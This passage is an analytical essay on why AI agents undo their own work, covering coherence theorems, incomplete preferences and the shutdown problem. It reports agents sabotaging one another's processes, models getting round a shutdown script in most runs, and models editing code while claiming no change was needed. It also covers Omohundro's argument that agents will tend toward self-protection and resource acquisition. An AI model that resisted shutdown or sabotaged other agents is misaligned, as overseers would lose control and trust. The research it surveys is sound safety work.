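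MAST counts a step as repeated if the agent has already taken it and taking it again brings no progress, which can be hard to judge. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models working on investigations, and step repetition was again the most common failure. But for Gemini-3-Flash, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition, such as rereading a file after editing it, is probably a normal part of exploring a problem.

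An agent can also succeed and still waste work. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Sahoo et al., 2026) found faults such as blind retries, missing checks or disordered work in 10.7% of the passing runs it examined. A score based only on the final result misses these faults. It also misses cases where the agent makes a correct fix, undoes it and later restores it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) therefore reconstructs the project's files after every edit and tracks three ways of undoing work: using the editor's undo command, restoring a single file, and resetting the whole project.

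Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, measured how much work models undo over a series of requests. They gave five models 60 clean programs and asked each model ten times in a row to refactor every program, which means tidying the code without changing what it does. A simulated user made the requests and never said what to change. Most of the improvement in quality came in the first round, but the models left the code alone in only 454 of the 3,000 rounds. The table shows averages for the 50 shortest programs. A part is a named unit of a program, either a class or a method.

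| Model | Code rewritten before the first round without edits | Parts added and later deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.5 times the original | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.2 times | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4 times | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.5 times | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0 times | 13.0 |

Deleting a part and later restoring it was rarer. GPT-5.4-mini did this 1.3 times per program, and the two Claude models almost never did. Claude Opus 4.8 was the first to stop, in about the third round on average. It then resumed and rewrote 6.7 times as much code as the original program contained.

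These figures may overstate how much work the models undid, because the formula seems to count a renamed part as a deleted one. The simulated user also resembles Rabinowicz's persistent trader, who repeats offers that have been refused. An agent that gives in to the tenth request may be obeying the user rather than changing its mind. Jiang and colleagues call the behaviour over-compliance and describe their simulated user as close to a worst case.

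They also report that models often edited the code in the same round in which they declared that it needed no change. On the ten larger programs, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 71.7% of the rounds with such a declaration. This evidence is weaker because a keyword search identified the declarations. The search found about 597 such rounds over the whole experiment. The model changed nothing in 430 of them, and Jiang and colleagues count the other 167 or so as contradictions. But an agent that finishes an edit and then writes that the code needs no further change hasn't contradicted itself.

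Newer models have since replaced all of these. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns developers that the model may end its turn before the work is done and may repeat existing code instead of merging it. The guide does not list looping among its topics.

### What changing designs can cost

Suppose an agent is writing a program that could keep its data in a database or in plain files. The two designs are about equally good, and each takes 20 steps to build. After every 5 steps, the agent rereads the record and reconsiders its choice. If it switches, it throws away what it has built and starts on the other design.

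To finish, the agent has to keep the same design through three reviews in a row. If it decides by coin toss whether to keep the design at each review, this takes 14 reviews on average, so it works through 15 blocks of 5 steps, or 75 steps. In general, if the chance of keeping the design at each review is p, the average number of reviews is (1 − p³) / ((1 − p)p³).

| Chance of switching at each review | Average steps to finish |
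|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 20% | 29 |
| 50% | 75 |
| 100% | Never finishes |

An agent that tosses a coin therefore wastes 55 steps on average. It ends with a program that it could have had in 20 steps, and nobody gains from the waste.

It could avoid this by counting the steps still ahead. After the first 5 steps, the current design needs 15 more and the other still needs 20. If the designs are otherwise equal, the agent will prefer the current one and never switch. It compares only what it can still do, as Decision-Tree Separability requires, so it isn't committing the sunk cost fallacy. An agent with a preferential gap between the designs might still prefer neither, despite the 5-step difference. It would then need a further rule, such as Wentworth's, of switching only to something it strictly prefers.

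Suppose the agent has cyclic preferences among three designs, strong enough to outweigh the lost steps. If it chooses myopically, it switches at every review. In 300 steps it starts a design 60 times and finishes none. A small penalty for each switch wouldn't stop it, just as paying $1 per trip doesn't stop the driver in the three cities.

### Telling the causes apart

An agent that forgets its decisions can look like one that keeps changing its mind. To tell them apart, we can change one thing about the run and see whether the reversals stop.

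| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or shortened memory | Put the earlier decision and the reasons for it back into the record | The reversals stop |
| Random variation between near-equal options | Restart many runs from the same point, then make one option clearly better | The runs split between the options at first, then agree |
| Repetition of text in the record | Remove the earlier failed steps but keep the facts | The repetition stops |
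| Several agents with different aims | Give all the agents the same aim | The reversals stop |
| A true preference cycle | Offer each pair many times, in both orders and with the full record | The choices form the same cycle almost every time, and the agent pays to go round it |

Some of these tests overlap. For example, restoring a decision to the record may also settle a near-tie, because the model then has an earlier choice to follow. A preferential gap would behave like a near-tie in the second test, except that slightly improving one option might not make the runs agree.

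#### Lost memory

Memory problems are common. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies 14.7% of the reported issues in such systems as memory and state issues. The most common of these were lost context and inconsistent information about the state of the work.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could run a simulated vending machine business for months. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to order stock, fill the machine and set prices. At each step the model received only the last 30,000 tokens of the record (a token is a word or part of one), but it could save notes elsewhere and look them up. Nine models each had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

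Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing, and every model went off course in some runs. This usually began when an agent assumed an order had arrived on the morning it was due, although the goods came later that day. The agent tried to stock the machine, failed, and often went off on a tangent instead of checking again. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku emailed the supplier every day about goods that had already arrived, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, while the daily fee used up its money. This agent lost because of a false belief, like the bird that attacked its own reflection.

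Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's memory filled up with the day on which its sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full. They conclude that long input alone can't explain the collapses. This doesn't rule out forgetting, because old messages start to drop out only once the memory is full. They also ran GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, which is a better test. If forgetting were the main problem, more memory should have helped, but the agents with larger memories did worse. There were five runs for each size, so this result is suggestive but not conclusive.

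#### Repetition of what is already in the record

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of the record's length from the effect of the mistakes in it. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Even so, within 15 turns Qwen3-32B had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

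Small error rates add up quickly over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. This assumes that p stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on each step fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With the number of earlier answers held fixed, accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Very large models were almost perfect when the earlier answers contained no errors, but they too did worse when errors were inserted.

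This effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In models that don't reason first, removing the history also reduced it, but telling them to check their own answers helped only partly. Reasoning models could carry out many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432.

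One collapse in *Vending-Bench* looks like the same effect. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing that it would use a tool instead of calling it, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Each message added another example of the mistake to the record. But o3-mini is a reasoning model, so either reasoning doesn't always prevent the effect or something else went wrong. Deleting the faulty messages and continuing the run would have been a simple test of whether they were the cause.

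#### Near-equal options

In the refactoring experiment, quality hardly improved after the first round, so the models were mostly choosing between versions of about equal merit. We would expect small influences to reverse such choices. When Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on one short program at five levels of reasoning effort, ten times each, the model deleted and restored more of its own work at higher effort. An agent that thinks longer about nearly equal options may just find more reasons to switch.

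Chance may play a smaller part in reversals than the coin example suggests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents on the same model often act alike when their records are alike. In one run, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If the same record usually leads to the same decision, a reversal is more likely to come from a change in the record, such as a new request or a reordered list of options.

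#### Several agents

Work can also go back and forth because different agents have different goals. Anthropic set three copies of the same model to convert one Python program to another language, but gave each copy a different target language and didn't tell it about the others. Over four hours, the agents mistook one another for saboteurs and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' processes. Some also locked the others out of the machine. Someone watching only the program would have seen it change from language to language, as if a single agent had cyclic preferences. The case resembles Rabinowicz's example of the married couple who lose money together although neither spouse has cyclic preferences.

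The outcome depended strongly on the model. Across 120 runs per model, most runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs of the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Anthropic doesn't attribute the difference to greater ability alone, because its most capable models often locked the others out before making peace.

Agents with the same aim can undo one another's work too. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. When they tried to compile Linux with it, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

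#### True preference cycles

Going back and forth between two options is poor evidence of cyclic preferences. An agent with a fixed, strict preference for the database over the files won't switch directly from the database to the files, even if its preferences form a cycle with a third design. The cycle would take it back to the files only through that third design. So when GPT-5.4-mini deletes part of a program and then restores it, the simplest explanations are that it was nearly indifferent between the two versions, its preference changed, or it was following the latest request.

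Language models sometimes make cyclic choices when comparing options in pairs, but none of these studies of long runs repeatedly offered an agent the same three options with the rest of the record held fixed. Without such a test, we can't say how much undone work comes from cyclic preferences.

### Plans and notes

Anthropic reports that several of Claude's first attempts to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab, a Columbia University group, helped to build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The agents used this tree to decide what to prove next, and they finished in 11 days. The failed attempts supplied only about 7% of the lines in the final proof,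 excluding standard boilerplate.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat of the project without that platform or a researcher directing the work. A team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as much output. We can't credit the database with the whole improvement, because the model was newer and the agents started with 47 results from the first proof. But the run shows that current agents can pursue one goal together for more than a day.

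A note or plan stored in a separate database can't affect an agent's later choices until the agent reads it back into its context. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day but never looked one up, although writing them may have helped it reason.

Carlini's agents claimed tasks by creating a file for each one, which kept two of them from starting on the same task. This didn't help with Linux, because compiling it was one enormous task. Carlini solved the problem by using an established compiler for most of Linux and the agents' new compiler for a random selection of files, so that different agents ran into different bugs. He also added automatic tests to stop changes from breaking working code, but new features and fixes still frequently broke existing features as the project neared the limit of the model's abilities.

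Another option is to use fewer agents. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, all with the same tools and computing budget. Once a single agent's performance on a task passed a certain threshold, adding more agents was unlikely to improve the result. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of working in a team in 94% of the cases used to check it.

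Agents can also learn from earlier runs. *SWE-Trail* (2026) used the history of past runs to guide a coding agent, which then took fewer actions and made fewer repeated file reads on average. With 1,500 runs in each condition, the share of runs at or below a given number of repeated reads rose by as much as 8 percentage points. The figure was nearly the same when successful runs were compared only with successful runs and failed runs only with failed ones, so a higher success rate alone doesn't explain the change.

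### Detecting loops

*Wink* (2026) treats three or more identical or similar actions in a row, or repeated edits to the same file, as a sign of an infinite loop. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) adds detectors for search loops and excessive rereading. Successful runs often contain repetition, so a simple rule of this kind will stop some agents that are doing well.

*TokenEconomizer* (2026) therefore checks for loops in two stages. A rule flags a possible loop, and a language model then judges whether the agent is stuck or still making progress, for instance because its errors are changing. The model sees some running totals and the last 24 actions, and is instructed not to judge the agent stuck if there is any sign of progress.

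Such a detector should catch an agent that keeps retrying a failed test. It may miss one that alternates between two designs, because the agent may never repeat an action three times in a row and its errors keep changing. If the agent works on each design for 20 steps before switching, the last 24 actions will usually show only one switch. To catch the alternation, the detector would have to keep a separate list of the agent's major decisions and compare each new decision with the earlier ones.

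### When going back is right

Reversing a decision can also save work. Suppose that after 10 steps on the database, a test shows that finishing it will take 40 more, while the plain files would still take 20. By switching, the agent finishes at step 30 instead of step 50. A switching penalty that counts only the work of starting again would allow this, but adding more than 20 steps to that penalty would keep the agent on the database.

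Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by returning to an approach he had discarded. After a reviewer's question exposed a gap in 1993, he spent a year trying to fix it and was close to giving up when he realized that the earlier approach could repair it.

An agent could separate most of these cases from pointless reversals by reopening a decision only if the record now contains relevant information that it lacked when the agent decided. A test result or a new requirement would count, but another reading of the same facts would not. This rule would have kept the coin-tossing agent on its first design. It would also have allowed a recovery that Backlund and Petersson describe in a run of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agent declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery email had arrived after its failed attempt to stock the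 machine. It tried again, filled the machine and made some sales.

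## What this means for agents that plan over long horizons

An agent that keeps rebuilding half-finished designs wastes effort it could have spent on its goal, so we might expect more capable agents to do this less. Some AI researchers go much further, using what is known as the coherence argument. They hold that capable agents will avoid dominated sequences of choices, and that an agent can reliably avoid them only by acting as an expected-utility maximizer.

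An agent maximizes expected utility if we can assign each possible result a number, its utility, so that the agent always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by how probable it thinks each result is. In an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an apple has a utility of 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to trade the agent's apple for a coin toss that gives it an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The toss has an expected utility of half of 2 plus half of 1.5, or 1.75, which is more than the apple's 1, so the agent accepts.

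Yudkowsky also describes Alice, who has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another for three apples. She ends with an orange and five apples, three fewer than she started with. She paid four apples for each orange and sold them for two and three, so no fixed price of oranges explains her trades. Yudkowsky claims only that a consistent trader behaves as if they had a price in mind, not that they actually have one. He accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But if a machine's remaining mistakes were too subtle for people to notice, it would still look like a utility maximizer.

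Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-improvement leads systems towards having coherent preferences. He also argued that almost any agent with such preferences will protect itself and acquire resources, because most goals are easier to achieve that way. This is why the coherence argument matters to people who worry about dangerous AI.

The argument is a prediction, whereas Gustafsson's claims are about what rationality requires. Even if he is right that the driver in the three cities has irrational preferences, the driver may keep them. A capable agent might also avoid losses by following a rule that rationality doesn't require.

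### What the theorems prove

Supporters of the coherence argument often cite theorems for it. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley objects that none of these theorems proves the claim the argument needs, which is that an agent is liable to choose a dominated sequence unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.

| Theorem | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | We can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. | Any mention of losses |
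| Savage | A similar result, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any mention of losses |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another result of this kind | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book theorems | A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone whose degrees of confidence break the laws of probability, or who updates them in the wrong way. | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of confidence that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities. | Any mention of preferences or losses |
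| Complete Class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no possible circumstance. | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

Independence means that if an agent prefers X to Y, mixing the same chance of Z into both doesn't change that preference. Continuity means that if an agent ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it ranks some gamble between X and Z above Y and another below Y.

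The Complete Class Theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs, but it doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences, such as the graduate torn between law and poetry. Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked Completeness and treated preferences without cycles as if they ranked every pair of options.

Some commenters on Thornley's post objected that the theorems he discusses are obviously coherence theorems. Thornley answered that the name doesn't matter, because the claim people use them to support is false either way. This seems right, though a weaker result is easy to prove. If an agent would pay for every trade in a cycle whenever it was offered, a series of offers would leave it back where it started with less money. But this result rules out only cyclic preferences, and only for agents that would accept each offer.

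If the graduate has no preference between two options, she can either exchange one for the other or refuse. Extending the result to gaps in preferences by assuming that an agent with no preference accepts any exchange therefore adds a habit that she may not have.

In the comments, Gustafsson appealed again to Decision-Tree Separability. He added that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself support Thornley's policy of remembering past options, because an agent could also avoid them by having complete preferences. Thornley answered that he was predicting what advanced agents will do, so he only needed to deny that their choices will ignore past options. If either remedy prevents the loss, avoiding it doesn't show which one an agent has adopted.

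Other commenters argued that an agent might have to think far longer to complete its preferences, and that filling the gaps arbitrarily could produce cycles. For example, the graduate might prefer law to poetry, and poetry to law with an extra dollar, while still preferring law with the extra dollar to law without it. A defender of the coherence argument replied that the usual prediction is only that advanced AI will be coherent enough that people can't rely on its inconsistencies to shut it down.

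### A theorem without trades

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) offers a later defence that involves no trades or exploiters. An agent moves from state to state, knows where every action leads, and cares only about the final state. We ask which values for the final states would make its choices optimal. If every final state has the same value, any choices are optimal. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some ways of choosing are optimal only in that case.

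The simplest example is an agent that could move to any state at every step but always stays where it is. It stays in A when it could move to B, so A must be at least as good as B. By the same reasoning, B must be at least as good as A. This holds for every pair, so all the states must be equally good.

The driver in the three cities also fails this test if a state is just a city. On the last day it would choose C over A, B over C and A over B, depending on where it was. These choices can all be best only if the cities are equally good. But if a state also includes the money spent, the driver passes, because its choices are best for someone who wants to make as many trips as possible. We know the driver doesn't want this, but we can't tell that from its trips alone.

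A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* described a more general version of this problem. If each state includes a record of how the agent got there, different paths never lead to the same state, and we can describe anything the agent does as the best way to get where it ends up. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* gives a partial answer. The theorem applies most strongly when an agent acts now to influence something much later and doesn't care what happens in between. A system whose behavior doesn't fit any such distant goal must be aiming mostly at things close to its present choices.

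This is a better argument about long-horizon agents than any story about a trader, but it doesn't show that they must have complete preferences. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between every pair of states and follows Wentworth's earlier rule of moving only to something it strictly prefers. It will always stay where it is, like the agent in the example. It fails the test, but it never ends up with less than it could have had. Another commenter objected that the theorem starts by assigning values to results, although a coherence theorem is supposed to show why an agent should have such values. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the proof also fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

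Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also concludes that the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility fails, although he thinks the way it fails helps us understand how to model advanced AI. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that even if other agents or the environment can exploit an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility, this won't necessarily drive the agent to start maximizing it.

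### What would make the loss disappear

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) identifies three ways losses could make agents more coherent, even if no one involved has heard of a coherence theorem. An agent might reform its own preferences, its designers or its training might change them, or more coherent agents might outcompete it.

Grace's example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for something no better than the $5 membership. If the assistant cares about the user's money, it has a reason to change how it chooses, and its designers have a reason to change it even if it doesn't notice the loss.

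Competition puts less pressure on an agent to fix its preferences when nobody gains from its losses. Omohundro accepts that evolution and markets act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. But he expects a self-improving AI to look for every possible weakness in itself and remove each one "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources." Whether a repair is worth making therefore depends partly on how long the agent will keep acting. The driver wastes about $1 a day, so if working out a consistent ranking of the cities would cost it $100 in effort, the repair would pay for itself after about 100 days. An agent that could drive on only three days would lose more by repairing its preferences than by keeping them.

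Training can also correct a loss only if the loss affects what the training process measures. Suppose one coding agent finishes a program in 20 steps, while another switches designs repeatedly and takes 75. If training rewards only a working program, both get the same score. If it also subtracts points for each step, the first scores higher. A long horizon can make correction harder, because a loss that takes months to build up will appear in relatively few training runs.

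Grace thinks that the pressure towards coherence is real but that nobody knows how strong it is. People still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, though well-designed computers have already done some things that took humans that long. Grace expects more coherent agents to pursue their goals more forcefully, because they waste less effort working against themselves. For the same reason, a company whose three chief executives take turns reversing one another's policies would achieve more under any one of them.

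Even so, some gaps may persist. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One is happy to stay, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off. The graduate is torn like the second couple, but she has less reason to resolve the conflict because she already has a job she values and loses nothing by keeping it.

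### Which remedy the agent adopts

Even when a loss leads to a change, the agent needn't become a utility maximizer. The table shows how four remedies would work for the driver, which starts in A with 300 days ahead.

| Remedy | What the driver does | Do fixed utilities for city and money explain its choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing its preferences | It gives up its preference for C over A and stays at home. | Yes |
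| Remembering past options | It may travel as far as B but won't pay to return to A. | No. If it had always lived in B, it would pay to move to A. |
| Keeping to a plan | It plans to stay in A and turns down C even on the last day. | No. It would go to C on that day if it had no plan. |
| Paying to bind itself | It pays someone to close the road, and stays in A. | No. It pays for something it could have kept for free. |

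The first three remedies prevent the driver from paying for a circuit, but only the first gives it a ranking that doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Even then, it maximizes utility only when it knows the results of its choices. To maximize expected utility in general, its preferences between gambles would also have to satisfy Independence and Continuity.

The driver also has no best way to repair its preferences. If it gives up preferring C to A, it will stay in A at no cost. If it gives up preferring B to C, it will go to C for $1, and if it gives up preferring A to B, it will go to B for $2. It already ranks these three results in a circle, so for each repair there is another it likes better, though it would prefer any of them to driving for 300 days. Grace similarly notes that there may be no well-defined right way to correct inconsistent preferences.

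The other remedies may also be easier to apply. Developers can give a language-model agent a list of its past decisions without retraining the model, and telling the agent to follow that list might remove most of the waste. There would then be little reason to change the agent's underlying preferences.

### Why some researchers want preferential gaps

If agents can keep preference gaps without losing anything, designers might create such gaps on purpose. Thornley proposes this as a solution to the shutdown problem, the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

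*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. The theorem assumes, among other things, that an agent uses backward induction and has no objection to tampering with its shutdown button for its own sake. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Thornley also argued that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

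Indifference between shutting down and carrying on wouldn't solve this for long, because any small improvement to either would create a preference, whereas a preferential gap could remain after the improvement. Thornley therefore wants agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would prefer earning $20 in a two-hour run to earning $10 in a two-hour run, but would have no preference between either of these and any five-hour run.

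A gap alone would still permit the agent to resist shutdown, just as the graduate's gap permits her to pay $50. To rule this out, the agent must also compare its plans separately for each length of run. Suppose that blocking the shutdown button costs the agent $5 and makes a longer run more likely, but that it might run for two hours or five whether or not it blocks the button. If its earnings are otherwise the same, blocking leaves it with $5 less at either length, so blocking looks like a waste of money.

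Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave in roughly this way. The agents collected coins on a grid and could make a game longer by moving onto a button. Training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had, and for varying how long their games lasted. Neutrality measures this variation as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible length. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both coins and Neutrality.

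Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers two, an ordinary agent always extends the game and gets two, while a neutral agent gets 1.5 on average. If the long game offered 101 coins, the neutral agent would average only 51. It would still receive the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues compare its coins only with what it could have collected in a game of the same length. They acknowledge that this differs from ordinary usefulness.

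This drawback arises mainly when the agent can affect how long it runs. In many of those situations, its designers want it to leave the decision to people. But an agent on a project lasting several months may need to keep itself running as part of the job, for instance by renewing its server lease. A neutral agent might do this only some of the time, so its users would have to renew the lease themselves or accept interruptions.

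Thorstad also doubts that the shutdown problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem suggests, because the theorem doesn't include a request to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who prefers to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request could likewise change what an AI agent prefers, either because the agent cares about respecting people's wishes or because it takes the request as a warning that continuing would be harmful.

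Thorstad supports this with Schlatter and colleagues' tests of thirteen older models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs while working through maths problems. With an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test of three leading models, telling them exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. The tests involved no serious harm, so they are limited evidence of how an agent would behave with much more at stake. And a request works as a warning only if the agent thinks the person making it might know better.

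*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that AI systems should handle incomplete preferences for a different reason, because people have them. Developers often train a model by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who is torn may pick the first answer one day and the second the next. A system that assumes her preferences are complete will treat this as a sign that she is not fully rational. It may then have less reason to leave decisions to her, especially if it is already confident about what she wants.

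One proposal is to give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the agent's other tasks. If obeying were instead worth a fixed 1,000 points, the agent would disobey for a task worth 1,001. With absolute priority, it compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. Whether it should prefer to stay on or shut down then depends on what the person has asked for.

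This violates Continuity, because no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. The agent therefore doesn't maximize expected utility in the ordinary sense, even if its preferences are complete and transitive. It still has a favourite in any finite set of known results, so when results are known it can avoid the losses that cyclic or incomplete preferences cause. But if it applies the same priority to probabilities, it will give up a whole project to reduce the chance of disobeying by one in a billion. To be useful, it would need some way to ignore very small risks.
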